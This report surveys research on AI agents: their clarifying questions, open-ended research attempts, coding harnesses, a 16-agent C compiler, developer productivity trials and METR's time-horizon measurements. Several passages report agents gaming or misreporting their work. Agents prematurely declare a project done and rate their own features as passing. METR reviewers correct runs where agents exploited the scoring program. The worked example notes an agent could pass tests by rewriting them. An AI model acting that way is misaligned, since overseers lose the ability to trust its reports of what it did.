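Asking questions on every task would waste people's time, so an agent also has to recognise which tasks need them. Most of the models were poor at this. Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished vague reports from complete ones with 89% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 with 84%. Even 89% may not be enough if vague tasks are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks are vague and the agent classifies both kinds with 89% accuracy. It will ask about 89 of the vague tasks and 99 of the clear ones, so more than half of its questions will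 be unnecessary.

The agents also asked some questions they could have answered by searching the project. DeepSeek-V2 and Llama asked which files to change in about 30% of cases. Qwen 3 Coder asked less often, but sometimes searched for the files even after getting the answer.

The simulated user replied at once, however many questions it was asked, so c was close to zero. The experiment shows that answers help, but not whether they are worth a busy person's time. The rewritten reports were also vaguer than most real ones, which tend to include more technical detail. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that some models did well without asking because these public projects were in their training data.

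Later work focuses on which questions to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of information improve an agent's chance of completing a software task, and considers which questions users can answer. It uses the results to train a model to ask better questions. It covers only a single round of questions, so it doesn't address when to interrupt a day-long job. It also describes other recent methods, including some that estimate the agent's uncertainty to decide when to ask and some that weigh the burden on the user against the chance of success.

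Agents may guess by default partly because they are trained on results. If a program scores each attempt and nobody is there to answer questions, an agent that stops to ask scores 0. One that guesses and is right a fifth of the time scores 0.2 on average, so the training favours guessing. Developers could add a simulated user to answer questions and subtract a small amount from the score for each one. The agent will ask too many questions if that penalty is too low and go back to guessing if it is too high.

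### Work without an agreed test of success

An agent cannot find out which research idea is worth a month of work by asking questions or searching the files. The evaluation group METR added tasks that need this kind of judgment to its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026).

In one such task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the staff judged none of the designs good enough for METR to use. The newest models came closer. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". The bar was evidently lower than METR's standard for its own research.

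Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at another task, scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably the test that METR (2026) had already used on Opus 5.5 in September. That test draws on *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which contains 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, politics and other subjects. Experts rated each critique on qualities such as how central the point it attacks is to the position and how well the attack succeeds. One scoring method checks whether a model ranks two critiques of the same position in the same order as the experts did.

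Agents can struggle to invent new methods even when the result is measurable. The AI company Prime Intellect had several models without internet access, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, research model training. They could test their ideas and build on the ones that helped. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they carried them out and how they interpreted noisy results. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked best all resembled published ones.

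### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on open-ended work. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, and the papers' authors graded the results as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike what it was built for.

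Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and more money for experiments. The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nearly all the coauthors surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. For the second paper, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

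Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing experiments. The one studying personas had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but settled on the first method after five hours. Each agent finished with more than half of its budget for model calls unspent.

The agents could also request reviews from other AI systems, including a copy of the model that was given only the finished paper and a review form. That copy never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the graders' main objections, including the one about the hasty conclusion. But it listed these alongside many minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning the research. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer.

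Some failures involved explicit requirements. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them unread. But Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when experiments contradicted them.

### Lack of judgment or lack of training signals

One explanation for these results is that the models lack the judgment to tell promising ideas or serious flaws from unimportant ones. Their poor scores on philosophical arguments and their habit of treating major and minor criticisms alike support this. But the AI reviewers found the main flaws in the papers, so the agents had much of the information they needed and didn't act on it properly.

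Another explanation is that developers have few ways to train models for such work. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Agents' current strengths are consistent with this explanation. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but do much worse at strategic judgment. GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't lack originality in general, since it has solved open problems in mathematics, where a program can check a proof. Yet when the researchers repeated one of the two paper experiments with Sol, it made nearly all the same mistakes as Opus 4.8.

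This explanation doesn't easily account for the experiment by Prime Intellect, because the agents could measure their progress and still produced no fundamentally new method. However, Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which agents beat human experts at tasks with a fixed measure of success, such as optimizing small language models. A measurable goal may therefore help agents improve a result more than it helps them invent a method. The training signal for invention may also be scarce. If testing each new method takes a long series of experiments, it is impractical for a developer to run the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs.

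The two explanations are compatible, since a shortage of training signals could be why models lack judgment. The evidence suggests that this shortage accounts for much of the gap. Opus 5.5's improvement over the previous year's models also suggests that the gap can narrow. A direct test would be to train a model on many expert grades of research plans and see whether it then chose better plans in a new field.

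AI reviewers could provide such grades cheaply, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. But both papers in their experiment were bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. This matters because a model would have nothing to learn from a reviewer that rejects everything.

The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, at OpenAI from a "fairly underspecified prompt". This is only an apparent counterexample, because a short prompt doesn't make the aim open-ended. Developers have established methods for such training and standard tests of the result, so an agent can work out most of what the prompt omits.

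### Scoring that depends on judgment

These tests are few, and their results depend on people's judgment. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues forecast the chance that an agent's paper would receive at least a weak acceptance, and their median forecast was 30%. If that forecast was right and the two papers' outcomes were independent, both papers would miss that rating 49% of the time. The rejections alone are therefore weak evidence against the forecast. The low scores and the similar mistakes in every run are stronger evidence.

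The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have preferred their own approach. Blind review would remove that bias but add noise. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The argument test has a similar problem, because it marks a model's answer wrong whenever the experts disagree with it, even if the model's answer is better supported. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

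OpenAI has also compared how well its models do on tasks that its employees assign them and on METR's older, more easily checked tasks. The models did worse on the employees' tasks, according to Newsroom America, but people disagree about why. Real requests differ from test questions in many ways besides how clearly they define success.

For now, people can keep the open-ended decisions and give agents the defined parts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes this division of labour in the company's own research, where agents carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. A short question would have been worthwhile when the agent studying personas dropped two of its three planned methods after five hours. A researcher who read a one-page summary at that point could have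 objected before the agent worked the remaining 139 hours.

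## Coding tools, from line completion to whole projects

Programmers have gone further than most people in giving defined pieces of work to AI. In 2021, the best-known coding tool suggested the next few lines of a program as a person typed. By early 2026, a team of agents could write a 100,000-line program in two weeks.

### From the next line to a whole project

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. The researchers gave Codex the name and description of a short function, had it write the rest and ran tests on the result. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems on the first attempt, and about 70% at least once when given 100 attempts at each.

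GitHub Copilot brought Codex into programmers' editors the same year. It suggested how the code might continue, and the programmer accepted, changed or ignored each suggestion. When a programmer deletes a bad suggestion, the next suggestion starts from correct code, as in teacher forcing, so errors build up only if the programmer accepts them.

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many programmers also described problems to it in ordinary language and got back an explanation or a block of code. They still had to do the work of a harness by hand, copying the code into their project, running it and pasting any error message into the chat.

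*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could fix 2,294 real software problems from 12 Python projects on GitHub. For each problem, the model gets a report describing it and the project's code from before the fix. A repair counts if the tests for that problem pass and the project's other tests still pass. In the first experiments, a search program selected some of the project's files, and the model wrote the whole repair in one answer. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

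*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) put a model in a loop instead. GPT-4 Turbo could search the project, open and edit files, and run programs, and the software rejected any edit with syntax errors. The system solved 12.5% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for the best earlier system that couldn't interact with the project. Models have improved a great deal since. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that are easier to grade.

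Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI followed shortly afterwards with an agent that reused the name Codex, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). People can ask these agents to carry out a whole project. At first, users mostly watched an agent work on their own computer. Now they can also start one on a remote machine and do something else. This option has become more useful because agents that can handle longer tasks get more done before they need a person, according to a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026).

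### Why software came first

A language model can do most of a programmer's work by writing text, because changes to a program and the commands that run it are both text. The results also come back as text, often within seconds. If a test fails, its output usually identifies the function and shows what it returned. This is much better feedback than an airline's booking tool gives when it accepts the wrong number of bags.

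Programmers also had good ways to undo mistakes long before agents existed. Version control software, usually Git, saves successive states of a project, called commits. An agent that breaks something can compare its files with the last working commit or go back to it, though Git can't undo anything the program has done outside the project. The agent can also use the files and commit messages as memory.

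Developers can also turn the records of old projects into training tasks with a verifiable reward, because these records contain thousands of problem reports together with the tests and the code before and after each repair. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of how people use today's Codex, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) add that programmers can divide much of their work into separate parts.

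### One session from request to report

The session below is invented, but it starts from a real bug report that Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, reproduce. It concerns `sentencize`, a function that divides a text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it returned three sentences: "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!", "!" and "!". The report gives two more examples, "what??" and "HOW DARE YOU?!?!". In simplified form, the faulty code might look like this:

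```
for (i = 0; i < text.length; i++) {
  if (isEndMark(text[i])) {
    sentences.push(text.slice(start, i + 1).trim());
    start = i + 1;
  }
}
```

The code goes through the text one character at a time. Whenever it finds a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, it stores everything since the last one as a sentence.

1. The user pastes in the report and asks the agent to fix the bug. The agent searches the project for `sentencize` and opens the function, its tests and the project's guide for contributors. The guide requires a new test and an updated example in the documentation whenever a function's behaviour changes.
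2. The agent runs the existing tests. They all pass, so none of them covers repeated punctuation. It plans to add the three examples as tests, make the loop treat a row of end marks as one, run all the tests and update the documentation.
3. It adds the three tests and runs them. They fail in the way the report describes, which confirms that the agent has found the right fault.
4. It edits the code inside the loop:

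```
if (isEndMark(text[i])) {
  end = i + 1;
  while (isEndMark(text[end])) end++;
  sentences.push(text.slice(start, end).trim());
  start = end;
}
```

5. The new tests still fail. For "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", the function now returns the whole sentence followed by two empty ones.
6. The agent works out why. The edit moves `start` past all three exclamation marks but leaves `i` at the first. The loop therefore reaches the second and third marks as before and stores an empty sentence for each. The agent adds the line `i = end - 1;` after `start = end;`, and all the tests pass.
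7. It tries a case that the report doesn't mention, "I wish... never mind." The function used to return four pieces and now returns two, "I wish..." and "never mind." Nobody has said whether an ellipsis should end a sentence.
8. The agent updates the documentation, saves the change as a commit and reports what it did. It adds that the function still starts a new sentence after an ellipsis, in case the user wants something else.

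Even this short task depends on memory, a steady goal, feedback and an unstated requirement. A line-completion tool could help write some of the code, but the developer would have to do the rest.

| What the task needs | Where it matters | With a line-completion tool |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The agent reads the documentation rule in step 1 and needs it in step 8. | The developer has to remember the rule. The tool can suggest wording once the developer opens the right file. |
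| A steady goal | In step 5, the agent could make the tests pass by changing them to expect the empty sentences. It has to keep fixing the bug instead. | The tool suggests a likely next line in whichever file the developer is editing, including the tests. |
| Feedback | The edit in step 4 looks right, and only running it reveals the mistake. | The tool might suggest the same edit. The developer runs the tests, finds the cause and goes back to the line that needs changing. |
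| An unstated requirement | The report doesn't mention ellipses, so the agent makes a choice in step 7 and tells the user. | The tool completes the code without raising the question. |

The tool might well predict `i = end - 1;` if the developer put the cursor in the right place, but by then the developer would already have done most of the work of finding the mistake.

### Progress files and one feature at a time

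A small repair fits in one context window, but building a whole application may need more than one. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) compares the problem to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of its chat website, claude.ai, the agent failed in two ways, even though the harness used compaction.

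Early on, the agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half finished. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the application to work again. Later in the project, it would start a new session, see how much already existed, and declare the job done.

To address this, Anthropic gave the first session a different prompt from the others. This first agent, the initializer, writes a script that starts the application, creates a progress file and makes the first commit. It also expands the user's request into a list of features, more than 200 in this case, with steps for checking each one. For the "new chat" button, the steps include clicking it and checking that the conversation appears in the sidebar. Every feature starts labelled as failing.

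Each later session works on one feature. An online summary, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, describes its routine:

1. Check which directory it is working in, then read the progress file and the last 20 commit messages.
2. Read the feature list and choose the most important feature that still fails.
3. Start the application and test its basic functions, so as not to build on something broken.
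4. Build the feature, and label it as passing only after testing it in a browser as a user would.
5. Commit the change and update the progress file.

If a session ends unexpectedly, it leaves at most one feature unfinished. The list also gives later agents a definition of "done" that doesn't depend on their impression of the project. But the agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes. If it wrongly passes 5% of 200 features, ten won't work when the list is complete. Anthropic found that testing in a browser helped the agent notice faults it couldn't see in the code. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic had demonstrated the method only on web applications and didn't yet know whether several specialised agents would do better than one.

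In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness with three agents. A planner turned a short request into a detailed specification, a generator built the application and an evaluator tested it in a browser. Anthropic had found that agents rated their own work too highly. A separate evaluator was also lenient at first, and would find real faults, decide they didn't matter and approve the work. But making the evaluator more critical was easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

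Anthropic compared a single agent with the three-agent harness by asking each to build a program for making video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. Anthropic ran each once, and the harness's designer judged the results.

Some of this structure soon became unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early when it seemed to be nearing its context limit, so the original harness gave it a fresh context for each session. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't stop early, and Anthropic went back to one continuous session with compaction. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also dropped the rule of one feature at a time, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours without it. The evaluator remained useful on the hardest parts. In a music program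 that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything.

The advice to build one feature at a time therefore addressed weaknesses in particular models. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company later removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models. Good tests and a written record of the work should stay useful for longer, because human teams need them too.

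### A C compiler from 16 agents

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C without internet access. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks. The compiler could compile the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

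The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line. The model read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, or 1,400 for each line of the finished compiler. If a line takes about ten tokens, the final code is less than 1% of what the model wrote. The rest presumably includes reasoning, commands, documentation and code that later sessions replaced.

A simple harness ran each agent in a loop, starting a new session with the same prompt whenever the last one ended. The prompt's instructions were to divide the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, choose what to do next and continue until the compiler was perfect. No agent coordinated the others. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git accepted the first claim and the second agent had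 to choose another task. Some agents had special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and on how the agents received the results. The tests printed only a few lines and wrote the details to a log, so the output didn't fill the context window. Because Claude would otherwise spend hours running tests, he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent had its own sample, which stayed the same between runs so that the agent could tell when it had broken something. Sixteen independent 10% samples would together cover about 81% of the tests.

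This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. Linux was harder because the agents had to get the whole system to compile before they could tell whether it worked. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If Linux then worked, the problem wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and if it didn't, the test could recompile some of them with GCC to narrow down the cause. Agents could then work on different bugs in different files.

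The finished compiler passed 99% of most standard test suites and could compile well-known programs, including the game Doom. But it had serious limitations:

- It couldn't produce small enough code for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, used in most PCs. The code came to more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32. The agents used GCC for that stage instead.
- Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of turning code into a runnable program, were still unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.
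- With all its optimizations on, it produced slower code than GCC with all of its optimizations off.
- It couldn't compile every project, and its own code fell well short of an expert's.

Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations but mostly failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking existing features, even though he had already added automatic checks to stop such changes. Starting each session afresh protects an agent from copying the mistakes in its own history, but the agent still inherits mistakes in the code. Those become harder to avoid as the program grows and more parts depend on one another.

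The agents wrote the code without help, but Carlini watched for repeated mistakes and designed new tests in response. A C compiler also suits this approach unusually well, because C has a detailed specification, large collections of tests and a reliable compiler to compare against, none of which a company has when it wants an original product. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM. Lattner was generally impressed, and argued that software design and maintenance matter more when AI automates coding.

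Better models still made a large difference. Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude 4 models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

### How people use Codex

Johnston and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence on how people now use such agents. The number of weekly Codex users, they found, grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. To estimate task size, they had a language model read requests from a sample of individual users and judge how long each task would take an experienced person without AI.

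| At least one request in the month that would take a person | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour or more | 35.4% of users | 70.2% of users |
| 8 hours or more | 2.1% of users | 25.6% of users |

Part of this increase could come from people using Codex more often. If 1% of requests were for eight-hour tasks, 10% of people who made ten requests would ask for at least one such task, compared with 26% of people who made 30. So the table doesn't show how much the typical request grew. It also measures what people asked for rather than what agents completed, and OpenAI's agents still finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October.

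Some people now supervise several agents at once. At some point during one week in June, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents running simultaneously. Most users outside the company never ran two at once. The median Codex user at OpenAI had agents working for a total of 2.5 hours a day, but for the top 1% the total was about 71 hours or more, which is possible only with several agents in parallel.

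OpenAI collected all these data, and most of the researchers work there or had paid contracts with it. The Next Web points out that the company measuring Codex's success also sells it. OpenAI's employees are also unusual because they have unlimited use and colleagues who build the models. Outside the company, fewer than 1% of individual users of either ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous 28 days. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) warns that the task lengths are rough estimates from only 0.1% of individual users. The growth is too large for these problems to explain, but it doesn't show that people get more done.

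### Whether the tools save time

Becker and colleagues at METR tested this in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

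Earlier experiments had found large gains. In one, Copilot users were 56% faster, but they were building a simple web server and could see the tests it had to pass. The developers in METR's trial worked on projects with over a million lines of code on average, and knew many things about them that nobody had written down. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported having to make major changes to its code. In a separate preliminary test, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the main part of a task right but left out documentation or tests. Skipping the contributor guide would have led to the same problem with the `sentencize` bug. The developer who fixed that bug worked without AI and took 24 minutes, after predicting an hour.

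The trial provides good evidence about those tools when experts use them on familiar projects, but little evidence about agents at the end of 2026 or people working on code they don't know. Its most lasting result may be that developers misjudged the effect of AI even after using it for many hours, which casts doubt on any survey in which people estimate their own time savings.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that METR began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable and thinks the true time savings were probably larger.

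The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. This can hide a real saving. If all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for a third of them and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 17%. But if developers hold back every task where AI helps, the trial would measure no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

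A reluctance to work without AI doesn't prove that AI saves time, since some developers in the first trial used it because it took less effort. Agents also make "time" harder to define. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes, while an agent needs 90 minutes plus 10 of the developer's time for instructions and 15 for checking. The task finishes later, but the developer spends only 25 minutes on it and can do other work while the agent runs. Even if the developer redoes every failed task from scratch, delegation saves the developer time on average as long as the agent fails less than 58% of the time. Participants who worked this way told METR they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

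METR's later study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), reports a pilot from November in which every participant had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of people choosing their own, but the pilot tested two AI models against each other and didn't measure how much either helps compared with working alone. The goal was also easy to measure, which suits agents.

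Even when individual developers work faster, their teams may not release much more software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180% but released only 30% more software. Slower code review is a likely reason. Using data from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that after firms adopted coding agents, colleagues took longer to review each change, wrote more comments and sent a larger share back for revision.

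## Measuring how long a task an agent can finish

METR measures how long a task an agent can finish without help. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which we expect an agent to succeed at a set rate, usually 50%. Unlike the step horizon, it doesn't count the agent's steps, and the agent can make mistakes as long as it corrects them.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

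Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, applies it to a larger set of tasks.

1. **Collect tasks.** The newer set has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people between a second and about 30 hours, and a program can score each attempt as a pass or a fail.
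2. **Time human experts.** METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
3. **Run the agent.** The agent attempts each task about six to eight times. Reviewers look for runs in which it exploited the scoring program and correct those scores.
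4. **Fit a curve.** The curve gives the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

   P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

   METR chooses h and β to fit the agent's results as closely as possible. Groups of similar tasks get less weight per task, so that a large group doesn't dominate.
5. **Read off the horizons.** When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting the chance to 80% gives

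   80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the 50% horizon is two hours, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes when β is 1 and an hour when β is 2.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can finish, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long run also doesn't imply a long horizon. An agent that solves 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems has done a one-hour task 1,000 times, because it can start each problem without knowing about the others. In a single long task, such as debugging a complex system, each repair may reveal a problem that the agent can understand only if it remembers the earlier problems.

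An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all have had the same result on only 3% of tasks.

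### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of success then halves with each additional h, like the amount of a radioactive substance after each half-life:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the step horizon formula with minutes in place of steps. It has only one parameter to fit, so the 50% horizon, h, determines the horizon at every other success rate. For example, the 80% horizon is h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32h.

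For GPT-5, that would be 44 minutes. METR originally estimated 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The table compares Ord's curve with the logistic curve through METR's two figures.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success, constant failure rate | Chance of success, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 98% | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 44 minutes | 80% | 72% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
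| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |

On METR's curve, GPT-5 does worse than Ord's model predicts on short tasks and better on long ones. Self-conditioning can't explain this, because if an agent's failure rate rose during a task, success would fall slowly at first and then quickly, which would put the 80% horizon above 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

Differences between tasks are a better explanation. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within each task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half. Over the whole set, its 50% horizon is 97 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, or 0.21 of the 50% horizon. The agent fails some short tasks because they are hard and completes some long ones because they are easy. GPT-5 always solved some tasks and always failed the others, which fits this explanation. Ord's model could therefore be roughly right for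 individual tasks and still give the wrong 80% horizon for a varied set.

METR's curve-fitting method may also have made its 25-minute figure too low. METR's Alexander Barry found that occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the logistic curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When he counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change could only improve its record. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. METR had also been using a setting that made every curve too flat, which it corrected in March 2026, after publishing the GPT-5 figures.

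The two horizons aren't independent measurements either. Kwa (2026) explains in a note for METR that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so an agent that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Anyone choosing an agent for work that needs high reliability should treat the 80% figure as a rough estimate and test the agent on that work. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a single faulty task could change the result considerably.

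### The trend and the limits of the test

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Switching to the new tasks left this long-run figure the same but made recent progress look faster.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
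| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR didn't retest models from before 2023, so the first row of the newer results still uses their old estimates. The estimates for individual models changed more than the trend did. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The models themselves hadn't changed, and METR attributes the differences mainly to the tasks and to chance, with a smaller effect from new testing software.

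By early 2026, the best models could do most of the tasks, which made their horizons hard to measure. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, so few tasks were left to distinguish it from a better model. Its horizon reached about 12 hours in February, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Ajeya Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she raised her guess for December to over 100 hours.

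A few tasks can greatly change the estimate for models with long time horizons. When Barry left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the model may just be good at that kind of work. METR warned in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

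The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier set, and more open-ended tasks that test judgment. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. Timing people on such long tasks is expensive. METR typically had about four attempts at each task in the earlier set, and at that rate a 100-hour task would take about 400 hours of expert work.

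Past data also can't determine where the trend will go. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), four different models of progress fit METR's results equally well but make very different predictions. Even if growth stays exponential, the forecast depends on which period is used to estimate the doubling time. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the three newer doubling times in the table would give horizons of about 35, 59 and 125 hours ten months later.

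### Errors in the human times

The time horizon can't be more accurate than the human times behind it. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. For the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had successful human times for only five and relied on estimates for the other 26.

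Random errors in the recorded task times probably make the best models' horizons too long, because the longest recorded times are more likely than others to be overstated. Barry's rough correction lowers these horizons by about 30%, but the data are compatible with any reduction from zero to 60%.

METR's use of only successful attempts has the opposite effect. If two people finish a task in two hours and a third gives up after six, the recorded length is two hours, though the task would take a typical expert longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. If all the times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor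 of 2.3.

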